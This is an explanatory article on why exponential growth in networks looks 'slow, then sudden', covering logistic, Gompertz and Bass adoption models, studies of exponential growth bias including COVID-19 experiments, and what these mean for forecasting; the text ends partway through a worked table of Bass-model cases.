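# Slow, then sudden: exponential growth in networks and what it means for forecasting

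## What does "slow, then sudden" mean?

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate. A quantity that grows this way always takes the same time to double, whether it goes from one to two or from one million to two million. Rumours, infections and new means of communication can all grow like this for a while, because each person who has the thing can pass it to others. Writers on technology often go further and claim that whatever spreads through a network stays small and unnoticed for a long time and then quickly takes over. If they are right, people who wait for clear signs of a change will usually have little time left to respond.

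The standard illustration is a riddle about a pond. Lily pads double the area they cover each day, and on Day 30 they cover the whole pond. On what day did they cover half? The answer is Day 29. In *The Profession of IT: Navigating with Accelerating Technology Change*, the computer scientist Peter Denning (2018) used the riddle to ask how anyone can plan investments or a career around a change that they notice only on Day 29. *The Nature of Exponential Growth*, the first chapter of the 1972 report *The Limits to Growth* by Donella Meadows and colleagues, gives an earlier version as a French riddle for children, in which the owner decides to leave the plant alone until it covers half the water and so has one day to save the pond.

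If the pads fill the pond on Day 30, they cover a quarter of it on Day 28, less than 1 percent on Day 23, about 0.1 percent on Day 20 and 0.003 percent on Day 15. Denning would have liked a warning on Day 15 or Day 20, when there is still time to act. On those days the pond would look almost empty to a casual visitor, but anyone who measured the pads would find them doubling daily, just as they do on Day 29.

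The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil told a similar story in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). A lake owner sees lily pads on less than 1 percent of the water, goes on holiday for a few weeks and returns to find the lake covered and the fish dead. Seven doublings, a 128-fold increase, were enough to cover it. Kurzweil concluded that exponential growth is almost imperceptible until it reaches the "knee of the curve" and then becomes explosive, though a pure exponential probably has no such point.

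### Terms

The discussion of such growth relies on a handful of terms, some of which have looser meanings in everyday speech.

- Exponential growth: growth at a constant percentage rate. A miser who hides $10 a year under the mattress has linear growth; $100 in the bank at 7 percent interest grows exponentially.
- Doubling time: the time a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. The $100 in the bank doubles in about ten years.
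- S-curve: any curve that rises slowly, then fast, then levels off. The number of guests at a party often follows one, with a few early arrivals, a rush and some stragglers.
- Saturation level: the limit that an S-curve approaches. In a school of 500 pupils, no more than 500 can hear a rumour.
- Inflection point: the moment when an S-curve stops getting steeper and begins to flatten. At the party, it is the minute when guests are arriving fastest.
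- Penetration: the share of possible users, usually households, who have adopted something. If 30 of the 100 households in a street own a dishwasher, penetration in that street is 30 percent.
- Network effect: a product becoming more valuable to each user as more people use it. The economist Oz Shy (2010), in *A Short Survey of Network Economics*, gave the example of telephone service, for which nobody would pay if there were nobody to call.

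The term "inflection point" causes the most confusion. According to Denning's column, Andy Grove, then chairman of the chipmaker Intel, used it for the moment when a technology at least ten times better than the current one appears. That moment comes near the beginning of a rise, whereas the mathematical inflection point comes halfway up the best-known S-curve, after which each period adds less than the one before.

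### Two equations

Let W be the size of the growing thing at time t. Exponential growth follows the equation

dW/dt = rW

Here dW/dt is the amount added per unit of time, W is the amount already there, and r is the constant growth rate. A quantity twice as large therefore adds twice as much in the same time. The calculus text *Population Growth and the Logistic Equation* explains that each person contributes as much to growth in a large population as in a small one. The solution is W = W₀e^(rt), where W₀ is the starting size and e is a constant of about 2.718. The doubling time is 0.69 divided by r or, as a rule of thumb, 70 divided by the percentage growth rate. Growth of 1 percent a year doubles a quantity in 70 years, and growth of 7 percent doubles it in ten.

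Nothing in this equation ever stops the growth. The Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet knew that such a projection must end in impossible numbers, according to Cramer (2003), in *The origins and development of the logit model*, and asked a pupil, the mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst, to look into the problem. Verhulst added a term for resistance to growth. Verhulst published the result in 1838 and in 1845 named it the logistic curve. A common way of writing its equation is

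dW/dt = rW(1 − W/K)

K is the saturation level. W/K is the fraction of the limit already used up, and the bracket is the fraction still free. At 1 percent of the limit, the bracket equals 0.99 and growth is almost exponential. At half the limit, the bracket equals 0.5, so the percentage growth rate is half its starting value. At the limit, the bracket is zero and growth ends. The amount added per unit of time depends on the rising rW and the shrinking bracket, and it is greatest at the inflection point, where W is half of K.

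In logistic growth, the percentage rate falls from the very beginning. Growth resembles an exponential only while the population is small compared with its limit, as the calculus textbook from OpenStax, a publisher of free textbooks, explains. Denning describes the S-curve as growing exponentially up to the inflection point and slowing after it, which fairly describes how the curve looks but not quite how the logistic works.

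If the lily in the riddle followed the logistic equation, it would start at the same size and double daily at first, but its growth would slow as the pond filled. It would cover half the pond on Day 30, two thirds on Day 31 and 99 percent only on Day 37, so an owner who acted at the halfway mark would have about a week. The riddle allows only a day because it assumes that growth continues at full speed until the lily covers the whole pond, and few real things grow that way.

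The riddle also gives the size of the pond, but forecasters seldom know the saturation level of what they are forecasting. Verhulst's curve closely matched the past populations of several countries, yet when he fitted it to Belgium's population in 1815, 1830 and 1845, it gave a limit of 6.6 million. A similar fit for France gave 40 million. By the time Cramer wrote, Belgium had 10.2 million people and France had 58.7 million. In 1847 Verhulst changed the resistance term, his assumption about how growth slows, and got a much better limit of 9.5 million for Belgium.

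### Three claims in one phrase

"Slow, then sudden" can mean that growth at a constant rate looks sudden to observers. It can also mean that a share of some total passes quickly from negligible to dominant, or that the growth rate itself rises abruptly. Each claim can be true while the other two are false, and each has different implications for forecasting.

In the simplest case, growth looks sudden even though its rate is constant. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) gives an example from the internet. In two years during the 1980s, it grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes (connected machines), and the general public did not notice. A decade later it grew from 20 million to 80 million nodes in the same amount of time, and everybody noticed. Both steps are fourfold increases in two years, which means the number of nodes doubled every year. Ten yearly doublings also turn 20,000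 into about 20 million, so on these figures the internet kept to the same average rate through the whole period. The later growth seemed sudden because it added 60 million nodes instead of 60,000 and reached far more people.

If this is all that happens, a forecaster can predict future growth from the current rate. Someone who measures the lily on Day 15, knows the size of the pond and sees the daily doubling can work out that 15 doublings remain. The same calculation gives the date when a quantity growing at a steady rate will pass any threshold. The forecaster still has to judge how long the rate will hold, and the logistic equation shows that it may not hold for long.

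Market share can also change quickly while growth rates stay constant. Suppose that a constant 1,000 people use an old messaging service, while a new service starts with one user and doubles every year. After five years the new service has 32 users, or 3 percent of the total. After ten years it has 51 percent, and after fifteen years 97 percent. Anyone following market share would see almost no change for five years and then a takeover, although the new service grew at the same rate throughout and the old one lost no users.

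Forecasting a share therefore requires the growth rates of both the new thing and whatever it competes with. A new product that is growing slowly can become dominant if the old one is declining. The forecaster also has to decide in advance what total the share is measured against. A service may have nearly all the users of messaging apps in a country and still carry a small part of all the conversations there, so "dominant" has no meaning until the total is specified. This choice is easy to miss in the lily pond example because the number of pads and the fraction of water covered rise together.

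A jump in the growth rate is different because the growth process itself changes. World population is a well-documented example of a rising rate, though the rise was gradual. Meadows and colleagues put the population in 1650 at about 0.5 billion, growing by 0.3 percent a year, a doubling time of nearly 250 years. In 1970 there were 3.6 billion people and the rate was 2.1 percent, a doubling time of 33 years. They called this "super"-exponential growth, meaning that the percentage rate rises as the quantity grows. A forecaster in 1650 who assumed a steady 0.3 percent would have predicted about 1.3 billion people for 1970, little more than a third of the true number.

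Forecasters could not have predicted the later rise in the population growth rate from the 1650 rate, however carefully they measured it. The rate rose because medicine, public health and better ways of growing and distributing food cut the number of deaths, while births fell only slightly. A forecaster who expects a jump has to look for its cause outside the past growth data. In a network, the cause might be critical mass, the smallest size above zero at which the network can sustain itself.

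A growth rate that has risen may not keep rising. Meadows and colleagues expected around 7 billion people in 2000, unless deaths rose sharply. The population table in the calculus text gives the actual number as 6.08 billion, and shows yearly growth falling from 1.3 percent at the end of the 1990s to 1.1 percent a decade later.

Writers on technology tend to mix up these claims. Kurzweil's lake story illustrates a constant growth rate. But his 2001 essay also charts 49 calculators and computers on a scale where constant exponential growth appears as a straight line, and the line bends upwards. Computing speed for a given cost doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time of the essay. These shortening doubling times are evidence of a rising growth rate. The lake story offers no such evidence, and the chart doesn't support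 the idea that a constant rate turns explosive by itself. Someone who treats both as examples of one law will not know whether to expect the present rate to continue.

### Counting the things that never took off

All three claims describe what happens to things that succeed. The claim that growth in networks *tends* to be slow and then sudden is stronger because it is about how often this happens. Testing it requires counting everything that started small. Suppose ten products came to dominate their markets after slow beginnings, while another 990 began just as slowly and then faded. Every success was slow at first, but only one in a hundred slow beginnings led to success. Histories of the telephone or the internet leave out the products that faded.

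Online platforms come closer to a full count because they also record failures. In *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks*, Sharad Goel, Duncan Watts and Daniel Goldstein studied how things spread in seven online settings, from communications platforms to networked games. A cascade is all the adoptions that trace back to one first adopter. The vast majority of cascades were small and ended within one step of that person, and long chains of referrals were extremely rare. *This Post Won't Go Viral*, Goel's summary of the research on Messy Matters, reports that in 70 to 95 percent of cascades, one person adopted the product and it spread no further.

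*The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion* (Goel, Anderson and colleagues, 2016) provides a larger count, drawn from a year of Twitter links to videos, news stories, images and petitions. According to lecture slides from the University of Pennsylvania, the researchers started with 1.4 billion observations and kept roughly 350,000 cascades with more than 100 retweets. The slides leave unclear whether each observation is a single posting. If it is, about one in 4,000 reached even that modest size.

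A shared video is much smaller than a telephone system, and products with strong network effects may succeed more or less often than these figures suggest. Still, the figures show that it would be misleading to infer from the few hundred thousand popular cascades that small things on Twitter tend to become big. Denning is also cautious, because people's decisions to adopt a technology depend on friends, costs, business conditions and mood, none of which the curve includes. Denning notes that most forecasters who work with S-curves therefore give a window of five to 20 years for a disruption, and add that it may not happen at all.

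## Why does steady exponential growth look sudden?

Almost any chart of steady exponential growth shows a long flat stretch and then a steep climb. Kurzweil's "knee of the curve" is the place where the line seems to turn upwards. On a pure exponential, that place depends on the scale of the chart's axes.

### The knee moves with the axis

Take the equation for exponential growth, W = W₀e^(rt), and look at the same quantity s years later:

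W₀e^(r(t+s)) = e^(rs) × W₀e^(rt)

Shifting an exponential curve in time by s therefore multiplies every value by the same number, e^(rs). With yearly doubling, the curve for years 10 to 20 is the curve for years 0 to 10 with every value multiplied by 1,024. Without numbers on the axes, charts of the two periods would look identical.

Steady exponential growth seems to bend sharply upward because people usually draw charts with the latest value near the top. A quantity that doubles every year is at half the chart's height one year before the end, an eighth three years before, and less than 1 percent seven years before. On a chart that ends in year 20, the line passes a tenth of the full height between years 16 and 17. On a chart that ends in year 30, it passes a tenth between years 26 and 27, and the part that looked like a bend on the first chart now looks flat. Readers of either chart could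 conclude that growth took off about three years before the chart ends.

One geometric definition of a knee is the point where a curve bends most sharply. On an exponential curve, this is where the curve rises by about 0.7 units for each unit it moves to the right, so the knee's position depends on the units. Counting users in thousands instead of one by one makes every slope a thousand times smaller and moves the knee ten doublings later, which is ten years if users double every year.

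Steady exponential growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, like the one on Kurzweil's chart of computers. Equal distances on this scale represent equal multiples, so 10 is as far from 100 as 100 is from 1,000, and every doubling raises the line by the same height. A forecaster who wants to know whether the growth rate has increased should look at this kind of chart first.

In steady exponential growth, the percentage increase stays the same, but the amount added keeps growing. *Intuition and exponential growth* retells the legend of the inventor of chess, who asks a ruler for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third and so on. Each square holds one grain more than all the earlier squares together. The 64 squares hold about 18 quintillion grains in total (Teichman and Zamir, 2022), while the first 32 hold only 4.3 billion. Anyone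 who follows amounts and ignores percentages will therefore always find, correctly, that most of the growth has happened very recently.

### When a threshold sets the date

A ruler who must double the rice on each square of a chessboard will run out on some particular square. Limits like his supply of rice are set separately from the growth curve, and exponential growth crosses each of them on a definite date.

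Suppose an epidemic has put 10 patients in a hospital with 1,000 beds, and the number of patients doubles every three days. The time left is

doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current size)

where log₂ counts the doublings needed. A hundredfold increase takes 6.6 doublings, so the beds run out on about day 20. Until then, every patient gets a bed. Three days later, 2,000 patients need 1,000 beds. The number without a bed has gone from zero to 1,000 within one doubling time, which is sudden by any standard, although the epidemic grew at the same rate throughout.

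The date the hospital fills depends on its number of beds as much as on the epidemic. With 100 beds, it would have been full on day 10. With 2,000 beds, it would fill only three days later than with 1,000. Slowing the spread helps far more. If the doubling time rises from three days to eight at the start, the 1,000 beds last until day 53.

The threshold can also be a rival's size, or the size at which a technology begins to affect most people's daily lives. Kurzweil's knee makes some sense if it means the moment a technology gets that large, but then the writer has to specify that size, which will vary from one group to another.

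An uncertain threshold is often less of a problem for forecasting than an uncertain growth rate. If the hospital has twice as many beds as the forecaster thought, it fills one doubling time later. If the doubling time is four days instead of three, the hospital fills on day 27 instead of day 20, and the error would be larger for a more distant threshold.

### How a share takes over

Market share bends for a different reason. Let N be the size of the new thing and M the size of everything it competes with, and let them grow at constant rates a and b. The odds of the new thing are its share divided by the share held by everything else. The total cancels out, so the odds are simply N/M:

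N/M = (N₀/M₀)e^((a−b)t)

The odds therefore grow exponentially, at a rate equal to the difference between the two growth rates. A share p is the odds divided by one plus the odds, which gives

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (M₀/N₀)e^(−(a−b)t))

and the change in the share over time is

dp/dt = (a − b)p(1 − p)

This is Verhulst's logistic equation with a saturation level of 1, or 100 percent, but without any resistance to growth. Both quantities can keep growing at constant rates forever, and the share levels off only because it cannot exceed 100 percent.

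A new product with 0.1 percent of a market has odds of 1 to 999. A 1 percent share means odds of 1 to 99, about ten times higher. If the odds double every year, the product reaches that share in log₂(999/99) ≈ 3.3 years. The same calculation gives the dates for other shares.

| Share of the new product | Odds | Years from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 0 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 6.8 |
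| 50% | 1 to 1 | 10.0 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 13.1 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 16.6 |

The product gains about ten percentage points in the first 6.8 years and eighty in the next 6.3. It gains a tenth of a point in its first year and about 17 points in its fastest year, when its share is around 50 percent. These gains do not depend on the scale of the chart. A share that follows the equation always rises fastest at 50 percent.

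How quickly a share rises from 10 to 90 percent depends on the difference between the growth rates. The rise always multiplies the odds by 81, which takes 6.3 years if the odds double every year but 46 years if they grow by 10 percent a year. Few people would call a 46-year change sudden, so the shape of the curve alone isn't enough to make growth look sudden.

Share figures also don't show whether the new product is growing or the old one is shrinking. The new product's share follows exactly the same path whether its sales double every year while the old product's stay flat, or its sales stay flat while the old product's halve every year. After year 10 the share rises more slowly, and an analyst who saw only the share might conclude that the new product was running out of customers when its sales could still be doubling.

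The derivation requires "everything else" to grow at a constant rate, which is a strong assumption when there are several rivals. The fastest-growing rival will make up more and more of the rest, so the rest will grow faster over time, and the new product will gain share more slowly than the equation predicts.

### Exponential growth bias

Exponential growth can surprise people even when they judge it correctly, because they care about amounts and thresholds. But experiments since the 1970s show that people also misjudge it, usually in the same direction. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, the plan for a systematic review, quotes the economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman, who define this bias as "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively". In other words, people expect growth by the same amount in each period instead of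 by the same percentage.

In the classic experiment, published in 1975, the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue an exponential series by intuition. According to Teichman and Zamir, 90 percent of the participants in one such experiment gave estimates below half the correct value, and two thirds gave estimates below a tenth of it.

Wagenaar described the errors with a simple model, which he restated in 1978 with H. Timmers. In a typical series, 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, each number is about 2.7 times the one before. In the model, people multiply at each step, but by far too small a number. If the true multiplier is e^b, they use αe^(βb), where β is the part of the exponent they take into account and α is a general willingness to give large numbers. In the early experiments, α was 1 or slightly more, and β was typically below 0.2. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, someone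 would continue the series by multiplying by about 1.2 each time. After five more steps they would reach about 400, but the correct answer is about 22,000.

The model differs from Stango and Zinman's later definition because multiplying by 1.2 is still exponential growth, only much too slow. The difference matters little to a forecaster, since both errors produce predictions that look reasonable for the next step or two and are far too low after that.

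People can underestimate exponential growth more when they see more data points. Wagenaar and Timmers tested the effect of extra data on 128 psychology students at Leiden in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*. Some students saw the path from 3 to 148 as three numbers (3, 20, 148), others as five, and others as seven (3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76, 148). They had 20 seconds per problem and had to assume that the process would continue "uninhibited". The students with seven numbers did worst, giving answers about a third as large as those from students with three. The fitted model puts typical answers at about 780 for three numbers and 320 for seven, while the correct answer was about 8,100.

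This is probably because people look at the differences between neighbouring numbers, which get smaller when the same path is divided into more steps. According to the model, the students given three numbers were no more sensitive to the growth rate, only more willing to give a large answer. If the result carries over to everyday life, daily reports on a growing quantity might worry readers less than weekly reports of the same growth.

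The bias also appears in decisions about money. In the first experiment of *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), most participants expected savings to grow in a straight line over 40 years. Someone who saves $1,000 a year at 7 percent has about $13,800 after ten years. A straight-line forecast would put the account at about $55,000 after 40 years, but it will actually hold about $200,000. In a 2009 paper on household finance, Stango and Zinman linked the bias to behavior outside experiments. They found that American households with more of the bias borrowed more and saved less, though other differences between the households may explain some of this correlation.

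People extend straight lines more accurately than exponential curves. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend linear and exponential trends in scatterplots, either by pointing or by giving a number. The participants' answers for linear trends were precise and showed little bias, which suggests that people have trouble with exponential growth in particular, not with extrapolation in general.

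### The pandemic experiments

The COVID-19 pandemic gave researchers a fast-growing quantity that everyone had heard about. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies run with American participants in March 2020. In the first, people guessed the number of coronavirus cases in the country for each of the previous five days. Their average guesses formed nearly a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they understated the growth over the five days by 45.7 percent.

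These people overestimated how many cases there had been at the start of the week, so they missed how quickly the number had risen. Conservatives did this more than liberals, so the error may come from political outlook or the news people follow, as well as from arithmetic.

Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, studied how the wording of a question about exponential growth affects people's answers. They asked 459 students at Swiss universities, all from outside science and engineering, about a country with 974 cases of a disease. The students answered without calculators. Some read that cases grew by 26 percent a day and others that they doubled every three days, which is the same speed. Some estimated the number of cases in 30 days, and others estimated how long it would take to reach a million. The correct answers are about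 a million cases and 30 days.

| What students read | What they had to estimate | Underestimated the growth | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | Cases after 30 days | 90% | 15,000 cases |
| Doubling every 3 days | Cases after 30 days | 67% | 256,000 cases |
| 26% a day | Days until 1 million cases | 42% | 30 days |
| Doubling every 3 days | Days until 1 million cases | 21% | 30 days |

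The disease would pass 15,000 cases on about day 12, so the median estimate from students who worked with percentages and cases was about 18 days behind.

The students also estimated the effect of protective measures that cut growth to 9 percent a day, a doubling time of eight days. These measures would prevent about 985,000 cases in 30 days, but the median estimate was 8,600 among students who read growth rates and 82,000 among those who read doubling times. When asked how many days the measures would add before the country reached a million cases, students who read growth rates gave a median answer of 60, and those who read doubling times gave a median of 50, which was correct.

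### Do wording and log charts help?

Doubling times clearly helped in the Swiss experiment, and asking about time helped even more. But the median answers in days are bound to look better, because a mistake of three days corresponds to a factor of two in cases. The share of students who underestimated the growth is a fairer comparison, and it fell from 90 to 21 percent. Even this measure counts students who exaggerated the growth as unbiased. The numbers also made the doubling calculation easy, because a thousandfold increase is almost exactly ten doublings, which take 30 days at three days each.

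Breaking a forecast into steps has helped in some experiments but not others. In the third study by Lammers and colleagues, American participants were told the current number of cases and that it doubled every three days. One group predicted the number 15 days ahead in a single guess, while the other first made guesses for days 3, 6, 9 and 12. The second group's final estimates were 173 percent higher. In Wagenaar's earlier experiments, working year by year had made no difference, because people used the same low multiplier at every step. The results probably differed because Lammers's participants knew the multiplier and only had to double each guess, whereas Wagenaar's had to work it out themselves.

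Plain warnings may also work. In another of the American studies, a three-sentence reminder that cases kept doubling every three days made people's guesses about the recent past less linear. Both interventions also raised support for social distancing. Most earlier attempts to correct the bias had disappointing results, and Lammers and colleagues suggest that people were more willing to learn about a threat that affected them personally. But in the Swiss study, even students who knew about the bias drastically underestimated the growth.

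The evidence on log charts comes mainly from Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*. They showed 122 volunteers charts of the first 20 days of imaginary epidemics and asked them to predict the number of cases on day 30. Each epidemic appeared on linear and logarithmic scales, and the vertical axis ended at either 1,000 or 10,000 cases. The 10,000-case axis imitated news charts that compared a country with few cases to one with many, such as Britain and Italy in early 2020.

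For the slowest epidemic, which grew by an average of 31 percent a day, estimates from log charts were close to the correct number. Log charts also did better at 34 percent. At 36 to 38 percent, people underestimated growth on every kind of chart, most of all on the linear chart with the tall axis. A linear chart with a suitable axis did about as well as a log chart at these rates. This demonstrates the moving knee, since the same 20 days looked flatter and led to lower forecasts when the axis left room for a much larger epidemic.

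The volunteers had received an explanation of log scales beforehand, which newspaper readers seldom get. The imaginary epidemics were also not strictly exponential, because the researchers imitated the real one by letting daily growth fall from 100 percent at the start to between 22 and 29 percent at the end. The experiment therefore supports using log charts to spot and compare fast growth, but it is weaker evidence about how well people extend a perfectly straight line on such a chart.

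People may predict exponential growth better from numbers than from any chart. In *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures* (2020), Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar gave people from many countries several weeks of real COVID-19 data and asked them to predict later case numbers. Showing the data as raw numbers instead of a graph reduced the bias in their predictions. Wagenaar and Timmers had also found in the 1970s that tables worked better than graphs.

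Another remedy is to show the inverse of the quantity. For example, land per person shrinks as a population grows, so either figure describes the same process. In Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, people made much smaller errors with falling series than with rising ones, and about a quarter of those who worked with numbers gave correct answers. The errors may be smaller because the largest changes in a falling series come first, where people are most likely to notice them.

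Training in mathematics seems to help people learn to overcome exponential growth bias more than it protects them from it at the outset. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, a 2023 study of the bias in graphs, people with more and less mathematical education did equally well before receiving any help, but those with more improved more afterwards.

### Do experts make the same mistake?

Students who answer in 20 seconds without a calculator are poor stand-ins for professional forecasters. An epidemiologist or market analyst can put the growth rate into a spreadsheet and get the right multiple. The experiments show how people estimate growth without such help, which matters for voters, savers and anyone who reads the news.

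Still, expertise may not fully remove the bias. Lammers and colleagues cite earlier studies that found it in people with mathematical training, people with experience of growth processes and people paid for correct answers. *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, an experiment on financial judgement, distinguishes arithmetic errors from conceptual ones, such as generally misunderstanding how exponential growth works. A calculator can correct only the arithmetic. The participants also strongly overestimated their own accuracy, and people who are confident in a guess may not check it.

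Political leaders who played down the coronavirus in early 2020, an example researchers sometimes cite, are weak evidence that people underestimate exponential growth. Leaders had other reasons to sound calm, and a remark at a press conference does not show what the speaker privately expected. No experiment described here tested whether ministers or their advisers would have acted sooner if they had understood doubling times better.

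Wagenaar and Timmers told their students that growth would continue unchecked, so anyone who allowed for a slowdown gave a wrong answer. Real forecasters have no such guarantee. Much real exponential growth is the early part of an S-curve, and people who have watched many things grow and then level off may have learned to lower their predictions. This habit may be sensible in real forecasting, even though it looks like a bias in the experiment.

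A number that doubles every three days grows 32-fold in 15 days, and people in the American study came closer to that figure when they forecast in steps. But 32-fold growth was a good forecast only if the doubling time stayed at three days, and governments were trying to lengthen it.

The bias can explain why an expert who relies on intuition would underestimate a steady trend, but it is not evidence that experts usually do so. To test that properly, researchers would give experts early data from real cases, including some where growth soon stopped, let them use their normal tools, and count the forecasts that were too high as well as too low.

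## When do the standard adoption models put the takeoff?

A takeoff is the first large, lasting rise in sales or adoption after a period of low sales. The standard adoption models all produce smooth S-curves, so none contains a takeoff as a separate event. The nearest equivalent is the moment of greatest acceleration, when yearly sales are rising fastest. It comes before the inflection point, where sales peak and the adoption curve is steepest. The level of adoption at that earlier moment depends on which curve the forecaster chooses.

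### Hybrid corn and the logistic curve

In *Hybrid Corn* (1957), the economist Zvi Griliches studied why farmers in some American states had switched to hybrid corn years before farmers in others. Hybrid seed, made by crossing inbred lines, yielded 15 to 20 percent more than older varieties. In 1918 the plant breeder Donald Jones suggested a practical way to produce it, and Iowa farmers could first buy some in 1924. They planted hybrids on 6 percent of the state's corn acreage in 1935 and on 90 percent in 1940.

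Griliches fitted logistic curves to the acreage figures for 31 states and 132 smaller districts, which reduced each area's history to three numbers, including a ceiling and a slope. The ceiling is the share of acreage at which adoption levels off, which was 100 percent in Iowa and 53 percent in Louisiana. The slope is the growth rate of the ratio of acreage already planted with hybrids to acreage still to be converted before the ceiling is reached. Iowa's slope of 1.02 means that hybrids went from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling in 4.3 years. In Georgia, where the slope was 0.50, this took 8.8 years.

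The third number, the origin, is the date when the change began. A logistic curve never reaches zero, however far back it is traced, so it has no beginning. Griliches therefore chose the date when hybrids reached 10 percent of the ceiling, as a sign that farmers could buy good seed in commercial quantities. Iowa passed this mark in about 1936 and Georgia in about 1948. The equation does not explain these dates. Griliches later described time in the curve as "essentially exogenous", meaning that adoption changes as time passes, without any economic cause.

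The adoption curve does not include the causes of the takeoff. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each region, and Southern farmers had no satisfactory ones until the mid-1940s. Seed companies went first to the areas with the largest markets. Griliches (1960) explained in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* that once good seed was available, farmers switched faster where they had more to gain. A 15 to 20 percent increase in yield adds more bushels on land that already yields well, and more money on a farm with many acres of corn. A forecaster in Georgia in 1940 would have learned more about the coming takeoff from the breeding stations than from the acreage figures.

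The curves fitted the data very closely, but Griliches had left out observations below 5 percent or above 95 percent of the ceiling, because small figures were liable to large percentage errors. The close fit is therefore good evidence about the steep part of the curve but almost none about the quiet period. Griliches chose the logistic over a similar curve because it was easier to fit and interpret, and he called his growth curves a "summary device".

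In 1961, the economist Edwin Mansfield derived the logistic curve from a model of how firms imitate each other. Suppose the chance of a firm adopting a new machine in a given year is proportional to the fraction F of firms that already have it. The fraction still without it is 1 − F, so adoption grows by bF(1 − F) a year, which is the logistic equation, with a constant b that varies from one machine to another. Mansfield tested the model on twelve innovations in four industries, including diesel locomotives and continuous mining machines, and found the results consistent with it. According to Griliches, an innovation's profitability and the size of the initial investment it required explained most of the differences in speed.

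### Substitution and the Gompertz curve

*A simple substitution model of technological change* (Fisher and Pry, 1971) models the market share of a new technology replacing an old one as a logistic curve, which becomes a straight line when the odds are plotted on a logarithmic scale. It measures the speed of replacement by the "takeover time", the number of years the new technology takes to go from 10 to 90 percent of the market.

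Peterka's *Macrodynamics of Technological Change* (1977) lists the 17 substitutions that Fisher and Pry plotted. Synthetic rubber had a takeover time of 58 years and reached half the market in 1956. Open-hearth steel took 42 years to replace Bessemer steel, with the halfway point in 1907. Basic oxygen steel took only 10.5 years to replace open-hearth steel, with the halfway point in 1968. Most of the points lie close to a single line when time is measured in takeover times. The main exceptions come from rubber, because the Second World War prompted a huge effort to make it synthetically. The case of plastic replacing metal in cars was partly a forecast. Its halfway date was 1981, ten years after their paper appeared, but most car bodies are still metal.

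A logistic curve accelerates fastest at 21 percent of its saturation level, about 0.3 takeover times before the halfway point. This puts the fastest acceleration in 1939 for synthetic rubber and in 1965 for basic oxygen steel. The rubber date falls just before the war that disturbed the data, so it would be hard to tell how much of the later rise the war caused.

The Gompertz curve rises earlier and levels off more slowly. The British actuary Benjamin Gompertz proposed the formula behind it in 1825 to describe how death rates rise with age, and later researchers used it for growth. In the notation of the logistic equation, it is

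dW/dt = cW × ln(K/W)

where c is a constant and ln is the natural logarithm. The percentage growth rate, c × ln(K/W), itself shrinks by a constant percentage each year. Growth is fastest when W reaches 37 percent of K, compared with 50 percent for the logistic, and the fastest acceleration comes at only 7 percent. A forecaster who sees sales accelerating hardest at one million users would therefore expect a final total of about 5 million from a logistic curve and about 14 million from a Gompertz curve.

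### The Bass model

The best-known adoption model in marketing allows for people who buy without copying anyone. Frank Bass introduced it in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) to describe first purchases of household goods, and tested it on the sales of eleven of them. Its equation is

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the fraction of eventual adopters who have already bought the product, and 1 − F is the fraction who have not. The first bracket is the rate at which the remaining people buy. Its constant term, p, represents outside influence such as advertising. (This p is not the market share p in the earlier equations.) The other term, qF, represents imitation and grows as more people buy the product.

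With p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, people who haven't yet bought do so at a rate of 3 percent a year at launch, when there is nobody to imitate. Once half have bought, the rate is 0.03 + 0.38 × 0.5, or 22 percent a year. But only half are left by then, so yearly sales are 11 percent of all eventual adopters. Sales keep rising as long as the buying rate grows faster, in percentage terms, than the number of people left to buy shrinks.

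If q is zero, sales are highest at launch and there is no S-curve. If p is zero, the equation becomes Mansfield's logistic, and a product with no users never gains any. Bass called people who buy because of p "innovators" and the others "imitators". Mahajan, Muller and Srivastava (1990) point out in *Determination of Adopter Categories by Using Innovation Diffusion Models* that some people buy because of outside influence at every stage, so the innovators are not necessarily the first buyers.

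Solving the equation from a start at F = 0 gives

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) ÷ (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t))

Yearly sales are the slope of this curve. They peak when their own rate of change is zero, which happens at

T_peak = ln(q/p) ÷ (p + q)

The fastest acceleration is the moment when the rise in sales stops getting steeper. To find it, one differentiates sales twice and sets the result to zero. Writing Z for e^(−(p+q)t), this leads to the quadratic equation q²Z² − 4pqZ + p² = 0. Its solutions are Z = (2 ± √3)p/q. The larger value of Z belongs to the earlier time:

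T_fast = [ln(q/p) − ln(2 + √3)] ÷ (p + q)

Since ln(2 + √3) is about 1.32, sales accelerate fastest 1.32/(p + q) years before they peak. By then the fraction of eventual adopters who have bought is 0.211 − 0.789p/q. This fraction approaches 21 percent as imitation becomes more important relative to outside influence, but never exceeds it. If q is less than about 3.7 times p, the formula gives a date before launch, so the rise in sales is steepest on the first day.

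### Two worked cases

For a product with p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, outside influence accounts for about a fifth of all adoptions. With p = 0.001 and q = 0.5, it accounts for only about 1 percent, and nearly everyone buys by imitation.

| | p = 0.03, q = 0.38 | p = 0.001, q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly rate of sales at launch | 3% of eventual adopters | 0.1% |
| Adopted after 2 years | 9% | 0.3% |
| Adopted after 5 years | 33% | 2% |
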